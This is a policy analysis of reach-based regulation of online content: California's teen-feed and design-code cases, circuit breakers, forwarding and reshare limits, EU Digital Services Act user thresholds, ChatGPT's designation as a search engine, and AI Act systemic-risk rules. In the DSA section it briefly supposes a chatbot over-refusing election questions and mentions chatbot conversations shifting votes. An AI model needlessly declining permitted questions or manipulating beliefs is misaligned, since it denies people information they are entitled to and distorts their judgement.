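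| Age checks | From 1 January 2027, treat users as minors unless the platform has reasonably determined that they are adults | Undecided | Too early, as the state had not written the detailed rules |

The feed provision survived because NetChoice had not proved its case, and Nelson expressly avoided deciding whether all such feeds are speech. In his view, the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely the First Amendment is to protect it, while one that merely gives users what they seem to want probably is not expressive. So a court has to know how a company's algorithm works before it can judge whether the feed is protected. NetChoice had named six platforms that the law would cover but provided sworn statements about only three of them, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Nelson therefore agreed that it could not bring the claim on its members' behalf.

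NetChoice's facial challenge failed for a similar reason. The law applies to any website where a personalised feed is a significant part of the service, and nobody had explained how it would affect sites such as ESPN, the *Wall Street Journal*, Airbnb or a chess website. Nelson acknowledged that current doctrine may make it unrealistic to show this.

He also wrote that the algorithms themselves are the only speech the feed provision regulates, because minors can still find other people's posts. This fits poorly with *Playboy*, where the programmes also remained available at some hours. The people who wrote the posts were not parties to the California case, and the panel did not consider what they had lost.

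The like-count provision let a platform tell a teenager that other people had interacted with a post, but not how many. Nelson concluded that this restriction depended on the message and applied strict scrutiny. The provision failed because California had less restrictive ways to protect children's mental health, such as encouraging voluntary filters for like counts or teaching families about them. A government that wants platforms to hide or display audience figures can therefore face a harder test than one that regulates the ranking itself, even though a like count doesn't describe the subject of the post.

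The decision comes closest to approving a limit on audience size in its treatment of the private-account rule. By default, a 16-year-old's video can reach only the people connected to her account, and a parent must agree before she can speak to the public. NetChoice argued that this singled out certain speakers. Nelson answered that a distinction between speakers is suspect only when it reflects a preference about content, and that a minor may send her connections any message. The rule also logically served California's aim, because teenagers who cannot reach a worldwide audience have less reason to keep seeking its approval.

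That reason is about how a large audience affects the speaker, whatever she says. The million-viewer law has no comparable reason, since it is meant to protect viewers from false beliefs. The private-account rule also applies to children, and a parent can override it. The ruling therefore offers little support for limiting how far an adult's posts may spread.

The law exempts sites where users interact only through sales or consumer reviews, much as the TikTok statute exempted review apps. Nelson called it a close question whether this exemption made the law content-based, but he held that it did not because it described commercial solicitation, which the Supreme Court has allowed governments to treat separately.

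### Counting the children in an audience

In March 2026 another Ninth Circuit panel considered a different California statute, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. It applies to businesses whose online services children are "likely" to use, and it lists six indicators of that likelihood. Two depend on the audience, namely whether reliable data or the company's own research shows that a significant number of users are children. Others depend on the service itself, such as whether it has cartoons, games or celebrities that appeal to children.

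The district judge had found that these indicators made the whole statute content-based. Writing for the panel in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2026) disagreed. A company counts the children in its audience by examining data it receives, not material it publishes. Any one indicator is enough, so a company that meets the audience test need not consider whether its cartoons appeal to children. The statute could also cover ride-hailing or payment apps that publish little or nothing. Smith did not decide whether the design indicators were content-based. He held that NetChoice had again failed to show what the statute covered, and he lifted the order blocking the whole statute.

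Smith's distinction is useful for drafting reach rules because it suggests that a trigger can depend on who is in the audience without depending on content, but it may not persuade every court. District judges in six other states have found laws on minors' use of social media content-based, mostly because the laws separated social interaction from news, shopping or other material. Smith distinguished those cases because the laws' definitions classified kinds of speech, and few of the cases dealt with definitions based on users' ages.

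The duties in the design code fared less well in court than its trigger. In 2024 the same panel had upheld an order blocking the requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, which would have made them judge content. In 2026 it also upheld the block on rules restricting manipulative design and the use of children's data, because their wording did not make clear what was forbidden. Penalties can reach $7,500 per child for an intentional violation, so a company unsure what the rules forbid would have strong reasons to restrict more than they required. Many of the other provisions took effect after the panel's decision became final on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026).

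### Is a prediction an opinion?

After Nelson's ruling, TikTok, Meta and Google challenged the feed provisions in their own names, which removed the problem of NetChoice speaking for its members. On 5 August, Judge Davila refused to block the provisions (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He went further than the Ninth Circuit, holding that the ranking systems behind personalised feeds carry no expressive message of their own, according to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026). He reasoned that the companies do not decide what is interesting because they are "merely relying on predictive modelling" (quoted in Swift, *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law*, 2026).

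The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the provisions during the appeal, finding that the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026).

EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that supported California in court, describes features that maximise engagement as a "content-agnostic" choice that companies made because it was profitable. The definition of the banned feeds supports this argument because it covers only selection that uses the viewer's information. A platform may still act on its opinions about what teenagers should watch, for example by showing every 15-year-old the same science videos chosen by its staff. It needs a parent's consent to base the feed on each child's behaviour, which is the part of the feed least like a newspaper's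 opinion pages.

The companies can answer that somebody always chooses what the algorithm predicts. Ranking videos by expected viewing time produces a different feed from ranking them by whether viewers will later say the time was well spent. A newspaper that prints whatever sells also follows its readers' behaviour, and nobody thinks it loses First Amendment protection as a result. Opponents of regulating curation, including the R Street Institute, worry about governments overriding such choices. If courts accepted Davila's reasoning for adults' feeds too, a legislature could change the ranking that most people rely on without having to justify the change as a restriction on the platforms' speech.

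His approach would also give more protection to a platform that used its feed to promote its owner's politics than to one that only tried to please its users, because the first feed clearly expresses something. In practice the two kinds of feed are hard to separate. Facebook's feed predicted what users would click on but also demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false. A company that wanted more protection could add a few such standards and then argue that the whole feed expressed its views. Judges would have to decide how much editorial judgement is enough, which requires the inside knowledge of algorithms that NetChoice did not provide.

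AI-generated content makes the question harder. Nelson's opinion calls artificial intelligence a "doctrinal and factual question mark all its own" and quotes Justice Alito's concern in his *Moody* opinion that even the people who build these models may not understand the models' decisions. California's definition covers media that users generate or share. An app that used its own model to make a new video for each viewer would not be ranking other users' posts, so it could fall outside the law even if it held a teenager's attention better than any existing feed.

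## Numerical limits on how far content spreads

California's law changes how a feed picks posts for teenagers, but it does not limit how many people may see any one post. Rules that set such limits come closest to ignoring content, because a computer can apply them just by counting. A platform can pause a post at a certain number of views, as the million-viewer law would require. It can also cap the number of chats to which a user may forward a message, keep reshared posts out of people's feeds, or restrict how often one account may post. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from WhatsApp, Facebook and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, before software could cheaply make a hundred versions of the same video.

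### Circuit breakers

A platform runs a circuit breaker by counting how often it has shown an item, in total or during the past hour. Once the count passes a limit, the platform stops recommending the item, though the author's followers and anyone with the link can normally still see it. Either the pause ends after a fixed time, so nobody has to judge the content, or a moderator reviews the item and decides whether it may spread again. In her Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Daphne Keller suggests a loose model from 1992, when Congress limited the number of high-fidelity copies that digital tape recorders could make.

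Keller also considers a harsher rule, under which a platform that amplifies an item past the limit loses its legal immunity if the item is clearly illegal. Platforms would then have a reason to check everything popular, and their staff might spend time on harmless crazes instead of serious threats.

The kind of limit determines whose content is slowed. Suppose that in one hour a newcomer's video goes from 1,000 views to 20,000, while a celebrity's goes from 600,000 to 900,000. A limit on percentage growth could slow only the newcomer's video, while a limit on total views could slow only the celebrity's.

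| Limit | Newcomer's video | Celebrity's video |
|---|---|---|
| One million views in total | Continues | Continues for now |
| 100,000 new views in an hour | Continues | Paused |
| Tenfold growth in an hour | Paused | Continues |

Keller's main objection is that such limits tend to favour people who already have an audience. In her example, a rule that no account may add more than 10 percent new followers a day would let someone with 200 followers gain 20 and someone with 5 million gain 500,000. Any hourly limit holds back breaking news, because interest in it rises suddenly. Even a limit on total views is harder on newcomers, who have few followers to rely on during the pause.

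A legislature could answer part of this criticism by counting views instead of percentages and setting the limit high. The objection about news is harder to answer, because a day's delay can matter a great deal for a video of a police killing or a report published on the eve of an election. Exempting news would require someone to judge content again, which the limit was meant to avoid.

Platforms would also object that a breaker slowing only fast-growing posts would stop them from recommending a breaking story, while CNN and Fox News could promote it all day.

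### A simulated breaker on Twitter

A proper test would require a platform to apply a circuit breaker to millions of people. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated one instead. Dozens of analysts had identified 430 misleading stories about the 2020 American election on Twitter, and the researchers fitted a model to 454 bursts of discussion about them, totaling about 10.5 million posts.

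The model is adapted from research on disease superspreaders. For each five-minute interval it predicts exp(*α* + *βv*) posts, where *v* is the topic's virality in the previous interval, *α* sets the baseline rate of discussion and *β* measures how strongly virality produces new posts. Virality rises with the logarithm of the combined follower count of everyone who has just posted, and fades over time.

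When the simulated breaker cut *v* by 10 percent four hours into each burst, total posts fell by 45.3 percent. Deleting everything on the topic at the same point reduced them by 55.6 percent.

A small cut has such a large effect partly because the expected number of posts depends exponentially on virality. If *βv* is 5, a 10 percent cut reduces it to 4.5, and the expected number of posts in the next interval drops by 39 percent. Fewer posts then produce less virality in the following interval. The result therefore doesn't mean that showing a topic to 10 percent fewer people would nearly halve the discussion. The simulation also doesn't show how far *v* would fall if a platform stopped recommending a topic.

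The breaker in this simulation also depended on content, because it acted on whole topics that analysts had already judged misleading. A law modelled on it would require platforms to limit the reach of posts because of what they say. Working by topic helps against AI-generated fakes, because all hundred versions of the kowtow video would count together. But a platform that finds a topic by its search terms would also slow posts that use the same words to correct the story. The simulation did not estimate how much lawful speech a breaker on all popular posts would delay.

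Much of the benefit disappeared when the breaker covered only a fifth of the bursts. The researchers therefore favour combining several modest measures. In one package, breakers covered 5 percent of the content, and the platform later deleted a fifth of the content they had slowed. Prompts to think before sharing reduced sharing by 10 percent, and large or verified accounts lost access after three offences. Together with bans that Twitter had already imposed, these measures reduced misinformation by 53.3 percent. The prompts alone reduced it by 26.4 percent, while the breakers probably contributed little because they covered so little content.

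The main advantage of a purely numerical breaker is that it can act immediately, while labels and similar measures against false articles have to wait for a fact-checker's verdict. Because of that wait, the simulations in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* vary the delay in hours.

### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp limits the sender instead of the item. A user can forward a message to at most five chats at once, down from 256 originally and then 20. The app encrypts messages, so the company cannot read them and the limit applies whatever their content. In 2019 a group chat could have up to 256 members, so one round of forwarding could reach at most 1,280 people, compared with 65,536 under the original limit.

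De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the limits on a model of real networks. They joined 6,470 public political groups around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia and linked any two that shared a member. They then simulated a message that starts with one user, exposes every member of the groups it enters, and spreads further whenever one of them forwards it.

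Compared with the limit of 256 chats, the five-chat limit slowed the spread about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold in some simulations. A highly contagious message still reached the whole network. Delay has some value on WhatsApp, because four out of five images in the data disappeared from the groups within two days. In India, though, a message could reach half the users in that time.

A forwarding limit slows a popular message without stopping it. If each person who forwards a message reaches *n* new people, and a share *p* of them forward it in turn, each round is *np* times as large as the one before, so the message keeps growing as long as *np* is more than 1. With five full groups, *n* is 1,280, so more than one recipient in 1,280 must forward the message for it to grow. With five family chats of eight people, *n* is 40 and the threshold is one in 40. Overlap between groups raises these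 thresholds somewhat. A limit therefore works best on messages that few people want to share, and less well on alarming rumours, which many people share.

The limit hardly affects someone who sends a joke to two friends. A volunteer who passes flood warnings to 30 neighbourhood groups needs six rounds of forwarding, up from two under the limit of 20. She can still reach them all, as can a propagandist, and both can also paste the text into a new message or use a broadcast list, which in 2019 reached up to 256 contacts at once.

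The study covered only public groups with a political purpose. Brazilian fact-checkers found that 10 percent of the 61 most-shared images in such groups were true, so slowing everything there would mostly slow falsehoods. The same is unlikely to hold for private chats, where most WhatsApp conversations take place. De Freitas Melo and colleagues propose temporarily restricting suspect users and messages, especially during elections, to stop the most contagious content, but someone would have to decide who is suspect.

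### Feeds without reshares

Resharing spreads posts on Facebook much as forwarding spreads messages on WhatsApp. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that more than a quarter of the posts in people's feeds are reshares. Its experiment was part of the same research project as the test of chronological feeds. Meta advertised the project to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 agreed to take part. For three months around the 2020 election, a randomly chosen group of them saw no reshared posts, while a control group kept their usual feeds.

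NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that political news in the first group's feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 percent. Participants also knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, one of the lead researchers, explained that reshares include potentially misleading posts but include even more content from trustworthy sources. Removing reshares was an imprecise way to reduce falsehood, since it cut political news by a larger proportion than untrustworthy content.

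The measure also changed whom people heard from. Friends' posts fell by ten percentage points as a share of the feed, while posts from Groups rose by eight and posts from Pages, which belong to organisations and public figures, rose by two, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). This supports Keller's concern about established speakers, though most of the gain went to Groups. Participants spent only about 5 percent less time on Facebook than the control group, so the company lost only a modest amount of their attention.

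Removing reshares from people's feeds had no significant effect on political polarization, but Cunningham (2023) warns against reading too much into this. The project's three feed experiments could detect changes of about 0.03 standard deviations in hostility between the parties, and all the estimates were smaller than that. This hostility has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. The researchers measured attitudes after about six weeks, changed the feeds of individuals but not of their friends, and ran the experiments when Facebook had already reduced partisan content. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect. At 20 times, an effect of 0.03 would become 0.6, more than half of the growth. He still doubts that social media is the main cause, because hostility began rising 20 years before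 social media existed and grew a great deal among people who were not online.

His point about friends matters most for a law on resharing. The experiment hid reshared posts from some users but left the share button in place for everyone else. A post could still go viral and reach a participant by another route, perhaps because a Page had written about it. A law that removed the button for everyone might cut the spread of both falsehood and news by much more than the experiment did.

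More targeted measures don't clearly change minds either. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the 2020 election, which showed participants less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure fell by about 70 percent, more than twice the reduction from removing reshares, but there were no measurable effects on attitudes. Before the experiment, the average user saw little from these sources.

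### Many accounts and many versions

A cap on posting is the simplest of these limits. The platform stops an account from posting more than, say, ten times in any 24 hours. Most people would never notice, but a newspaper, a railway company announcing delays or someone reporting live from a protest would soon reach the cap. A campaign with a thousand AI-generated videos would need a hundred accounts to publish them in a day.

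Accounts are easy to create. *Reclaiming the Marketplace of Ideas from the Digital Cauldron of Illicit Loves* (Tam, 2025) cites Meta's report that it removed 2.2 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the first three months of 2019. Drolsbach and colleagues also found that AI-generated misinformation on X tends to come from accounts with few flagged posts. A daily cap would therefore seldom affect those accounts.

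Generative AI weakens the other limits in a similar way. De Freitas Melo and colleagues could follow pictures across WhatsApp because people mostly passed them on unaltered, and software gives similar images the same digital fingerprint. If a campaign makes a new picture for every group, each one looks like an original that nobody has forwarded. The study's Indian data covered 5,839 groups. If 1,168 AI-run accounts had joined those groups, each could send its own version to five of them, and together they could reach every group in one round without breaking the limit.

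A platform can respond by counting linked accounts and similar posts together. Tam points to tools that already match near-copies, such as the system YouTube uses to find copyrighted material, and suggests that language models could help. But matching posts by meaning would make the limit depend on content. Tying every account to a verified person would make posting limits much harder to evade, but it would expose dissidents and whistleblowers whenever the platform leaked or handed over its records.

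### What Deezer's streams can show

Few platforms set numerical limits specifically on AI-generated content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews the policies of 40 popular social media platforms, collected in spring 2025. About two-thirds of the platforms mentioned AI-generated content, and most of those applied their existing content rules to it or asked for disclosure. Some restricted its creators' earnings.

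The music streaming service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, though users can still look for them. This demotion depends on how a song was made, and it applies from the first listener instead of after a million.

In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They make up only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Much of that gap would probably exist without demotion, because the upload figure covers one day's new music, while listeners choose from decades of recordings. Most new songs by unknown musicians also find few listeners, whether or not AI made them.

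Fraud makes the figures even harder to interpret. In 2025, up to 85 percent of streams of AI-generated tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, which typically means that someone used software to play songs repeatedly and collect royalties. If that share still holds, real people playing AI-generated tracks account for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams on the service. Demotion does not stop bots, because they do not need recommendations to find a song. The continued high volume of uploads also suggests that many uploaders never relied on recommendations.

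Deezer could measure the effect of its policy by continuing to recommend AI-generated tracks to a random 1 percent of users, much as Twitter kept a group of users on the chronological feed. It could also compare AI-generated tracks with songs that unknown human musicians uploaded on the same day. Without either comparison, it is impossible to tell from the low share of streams whether the policy has much effect.

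### Tam's case for a volume limit

Tam, who teaches political science, computer science and law at Vanderbilt University, argues that very high and uneven volume is itself the harm, whereas most defenders of reach rules say that wide circulation makes harmful content worse. She proposes limiting the engagement that any single item may receive, without limiting discussion of its subject.

One of her examples is a video that the activist James O'Keefe posted on Twitter after the 2020 election, alleging that a Pennsylvania postmaster had ordered the backdating of postal ballots. More than 81,000 users interacted with his posts, which led to over 122,000 tweets. Almost all the discussion of the story consisted of people retweeting him. He recanted in 2024. Under Tam's limit, people could still have argued about postal ballots as much as they liked, but one person's claim would not have made up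 nearly the whole conversation.

Tam defends the limit as a rule on the time, place and manner of speech, like the one the Supreme Court upheld in *Ward*. She argues that the limit applies regardless of the message and serves public safety by making networks of fake accounts less useful. She accepts that *Moody* protects a platform's choices about its feed, but points out that governments may regulate the manner of even protected speech.

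She also answers the objection about the George Floyd video by arguing that such a video can and should spread through several news organisations. A movement such as #MeToo grows from many people's posts, so a limit on one item would not silence it. Celebrities such as Lionel Messi, whose Instagram post after the 2022 World Cup received more than 75 million likes, have other ways to be heard.

This reply is persuasive if the limit is high. By the time a million people have seen a video of a police killing, reporters almost certainly have too. With a low limit, or one on hourly growth, the platform might slow the video before any newsroom noticed it, and the witness who filmed it has no other way to reach a large audience.

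Tam's claim that engagement is a good stand-in for harm is weaker. She relies on Mark Zuckerberg's statement that people engage more with posts the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules. Even if that is true on average, most of the posts with the highest engagement need not be close to breaking the rules, as Messi's post shows. Most of the most-viewed items in the British sample also had little potential for harm. Her argument would also help challengers show that the law's real purpose concerns content.

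Tam's wish to keep a few speakers from dominating what everyone hears also conflicts with *Buckley*. Another difficulty, which she acknowledges, is that courts developed the rules on time, place and manner mainly for public property such as parks, while social media companies own their platforms. She suggests that courts might treat platforms as a hybrid of public and private property.

Tam does not propose a number, and she calls the design of such regulation an unresolved problem. She thinks the fastest reforms would give companies a financial reason to rely less on engagement. One option she discusses is the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's proposal for a 50 percent tax on annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million. The tax would not require regulators to count views or match near-copies, and it would not stop posts from spreading at a fixed point. But the platforms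 would cite *Grosjean* against a tax that fell on only a few of them.

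## Duties triggered by user and follower counts

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on the largest online platforms and search engines. A service can take on these duties once 45 million people a month use it in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026. Other governments count the followers of individual people, and a few have jailed people over posts that spread widely.

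### The top tier of the Digital Services Act

The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. Under Article 33 of the Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, the Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5 percent or more. The extra duties apply only once the Commission has designated a service above the threshold as a "very large online platform" or a "very large online search engine". It has now designated 28 services.

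A designated service must look for the "systemic risks" that its design and use create, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must do this every year, and again before it launches any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks (Slaughter and May, 2026). It must also submit to independent audits, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user, publish an archive of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue.

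In November 2025, the General Court, the EU's lower court for such disputes, rejected Amazon's argument that an online marketplace cannot create systemic risk. The term comes from banking, where the failure of one institution can bring down others, and online shops do not depend on one another like that. According to *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026), the judges held that the Digital Services Act is instead concerned with risks to society as a whole, which a service can create simply because it reaches a significant part of the population.

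The General Court accepted that the same illegal post or product is more dangerous on a service with 45 million users, because more people may see it. It asked only whether the legislature's choice was "manifestly inappropriate", which is an easy test to pass. It did not require a calculation to justify the 45 million threshold, whereas American judges made the FCC justify its 30 percent cable limit.

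Amazon also claimed that the duties violated its freedom of expression. The court agreed that having to offer recommendations without profiling may restrict how Amazon displays its products, but found that consumer protection justified the restriction. Because the complaint was about displaying goods, the judges did not have to consider how a duty to reduce risk might affect political speech. AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reports that Amazon has said it intends to appeal.

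### Counting to 45 million

The Act counts "average monthly active recipients", meaning people who use a service or see information on it at least once in a month, averaged over six months. People can be included without buying, clicking or commenting. According to Prighter's *Recital 77*, companies may leave out bots if they can identify them without extra tracking. Companies do not have to track individuals to avoid counting the same person twice, so one user with a phone and a laptop may count as two.

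The European Commission (2023) published guidance on counting users but said it was not binding. The Commission can adopt a binding method, but had not done so when the first companies went to court. Companies therefore count in different ways, and A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) warns that their totals may not be comparable.

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, lost a case in September 2025 over how to count its users. Its website sells both its own stock and goods from outside sellers. Only the part with outside sellers is an online platform under the Act, because a platform publishes information that other people supply. Zalando had more than 83 million monthly visitors in the EU. It estimated that about 30 million of them counted as users of the platform part, based on the outside sellers' share of sales by value.

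The General Court rejected Zalando's estimate because a person can see an outside seller's product without buying it. Some product pages looked the same whoever the seller was, and Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information. The Commission could therefore count all 83 million users. Under this ruling, a company that cannot separate its users can have all of them counted. Zalando has appealed, arguing among other things that the judges wrongly presumed users had been exposed to outside sellers' information, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

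A week after the Zalando judgment, the same court ruled against the Commission in cases brought by Meta and TikTok. Large platforms pay a yearly fee for their own supervision, based partly on user numbers, which the Commission had calculated with a common method of its own. Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* reports that the judges annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have set out the method in a general legal act instead of in decisions addressed to individual companies.

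A company can also stay outside the top tier by reporting a low number of users. In February 2024 the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million users in the EU, 4 million below the threshold. That August it said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The *Financial Times* reported that the Commission's technical staff were checking whether Telegram had understated its audience.

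Services can also leave the tier. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult webcam site, in May 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). The gaming platform Roblox entered the tier in August 2026 with 46.6 million users, so a 4 percent drop would take it back below the threshold.

Even an accurate user count may be a poor measure of influence. Suppose one service has 50 million users who each spend two minutes a month on it, and another has 30 million who each spend an hour a day on it. People spend 100 million minutes a month on the first and 54 billion on the second, but a threshold set between 30 million and 50 million users would cover only the first.

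### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI reports how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's search features, but not how many only chat. The number was 11.2 million in October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. By September 2025 it was 120.4 million. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, when the declared figure was 159.1 million. A month later it was 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

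The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The Commission gives the start date as "by January 2027", and PPC Land gives it as the end of December. By then, more than a year will have passed since OpenAI's figure first exceeded the threshold, which is a long time for a product whose audience grew tenfold in a year.

The Digital Services Act, written before chatbots became popular, defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web.

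The alternative was to call ChatGPT a platform. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this would have suited OpenAI in one respect. A platform is generally not liable for what its users post, provided it acts on illegal material once it knows about it. OpenAI could then have argued that the chatbot's answers were somebody else's content, even though its own model writes them in response to users' questions.

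Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is partly a search engine and partly a platform. Users can build customised versions of the chatbot and share them with others, much as they share posts on a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse also think that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even when it answers from what it learned in training, because it meets the same need for information. This stretches the legal definition of a search engine a long way, since ChatGPT does not search any websites in that case and a user who wants a source may not get one.

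Others would apply the Act to less of ChatGPT. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that only some of its features are really search, and that finding a web page is different from giving a worked-out answer. According to Stan, the Act should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in an election, but it may not apply to a conversation about which of them to vote for. That kind of conversation changed voters' minds in the 2025 experiments.

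Dividing ChatGPT along this line would be difficult because the model determines when to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches on 46 percent of prompts. In the same conversation, a voter could ask when the polls close and get an answer from the web, then ask whether a candidate is honest and get one generated without a search. The voter might not notice the difference.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest a way around this. A designated service must also assess risks from its "related systems", which may include the chat function. This reading seems more workable, since the same model writes both answers. But the Commission has limited designations to part of a service before. It designated WhatsApp for its public channels, which had 51.7 million users, and Snapchat for its social network but not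 for private messages.

ChatGPT's search users alone were enough to pass the threshold. For a smaller chatbot, the outcome could depend on whether all users count or only those who trigger a web search. If 60 million people in the EU use a chatbot and 40 million of them trigger a search, it passes the threshold only if all users count. Under the reasoning in *Zalando*, the Commission could perhaps count all 60 million if the company's records did not show who had searched.

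### Whether "systemic risk" brings content back in

The 45 million threshold does not depend on what anyone says. The duty to reduce systemic risk is harder to classify. The Act lists risks from illegal content, which regulators cannot identify without looking at what it says or shows. It also lists negative effects on elections, civic discourse, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, all of which lawful speech can affect. A company that wants to show it has reduced the risk to an election will have to decide which posts or answers threaten one.

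A company can take some steps that do not depend on content, such as capping forwarding, making its recommendations less personalised or adding an age check. It could also demote lawful posts, as long as it explains the demotion to the people who posted them where the Act requires this. The Act lets the company choose first, but the Commission can then object that it has not done enough, which gives officials influence over lawful speech without a law banning it. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2026) accordingly concludes that the regime can lead companies to protect speech or to restrict it.

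An incident in August 2024 showed how an official might use the Act. Hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, the commissioner Thierry Breton sent Musk a letter reminding him of X's duties under the Act and warning about the amplification of harmful content. "With great audience comes greater responsibility," Breton wrote when he posted the letter. He was warning about an interview that would be popular but whose content he could only guess at. The Commission said that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president.

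The fines so far have mostly concerned matters other than lawful political opinion. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over failures that included its advertising archive. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. PPC Land also lists preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook over addictive design. None of these cases required the Commission to judge a lawful political opinion too risky to spread. This record does not cover anything companies did quietly to avoid an investigation.

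The Act has some protection against excessive caution. Services must assess risks to freedom of expression and media pluralism, so removing too much lawful speech can also count as a systemic risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect this assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. Outside researchers will be able to request data to check, for example, whether ChatGPT declines more questions about elections in the EU after January 2027 than before.

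American courts have been less willing to accept laws that combine size thresholds with lists of sensitive subjects. A 2022 California law required social media companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit found in 2024 that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to state opinions on controversial questions.

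### Business users and computing power

The EU's AI Act has a "systemic risk" class for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic calculations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer calculations, and reach is one of the factors it weighs. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The number of registered end users is a separate factor.

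Counting the businesses that use a model makes sense because many people use the model without knowing it, through a bank's help desk or a newspaper's translation tool, and the developer's own list of users would miss them. The EU's Digital Markets Act also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, together with 45 million monthly users, to identify companies that control access to a market. However, a count of businesses cannot distinguish 10,000 bakeries that use a model for their accounts from 10,000 publishers that use it to write news.

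Computing power measures a model's capability, and it applies before the model has any users. This suits dangers that do not depend on audience size, such as help with a biological weapon. It suits persuasion less well, because training a model specifically to persuade can make it much more persuasive. A fairly small model with that training and a large audience could matter more than a larger model that few people use.

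Developers of models in this class must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply names four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation, which includes attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 has a much simpler trigger: it applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The company must offer a free tool for checking whether its system made an image, video or sound recording. It must also embed hidden data in each one the system makes, identifying the system and the date, and give users the option of a visible label. The legislature later postponed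 the start from January to August 2026. From 2027, social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than 2 million monthly users must show people any data a file contains about its origin.

These duties apply to both a shoe advert and the kowtow video, and nobody has to decide whether either is misleading. California therefore combines a reach trigger with a duty that depends on how an image was made, and anyone may still publish the image. The law does not cover text, so it would not address false answers from a chatbot.

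The threshold also misses some of the systems most useful to people who want to deceive. Someone can run a downloaded image model on a home computer, where the developer cannot count users. An app that makes fake nudes of classmates could do severe harm with 50,000 users. The definition doesn't specify whether the million users must live in California or over how many months a company should average its user count, so a company whose audience briefly jumps to 1.2 million cannot be sure whether the law applies.

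### Maryland's law on political advertisements

After Russian agents used social media to interfere in the 2016 American election, Maryland passed a law in 2018 on paid political messages online. It covered websites and apps that sold such advertisements and had at least 100,000 monthly visitors in the United States, a threshold low enough to include local newspapers. The Honest Ads Act, a bill in Congress at the time, would have applied only above 50 million monthly visitors.

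Each site had to publish the price and the buyer's name and contact details within 48 hours of a sale, and keep them online for a year after the election. It also had to collect records that state officials could inspect on request. The *Washington Post*, the *Baltimore Sun* and several smaller papers sued.

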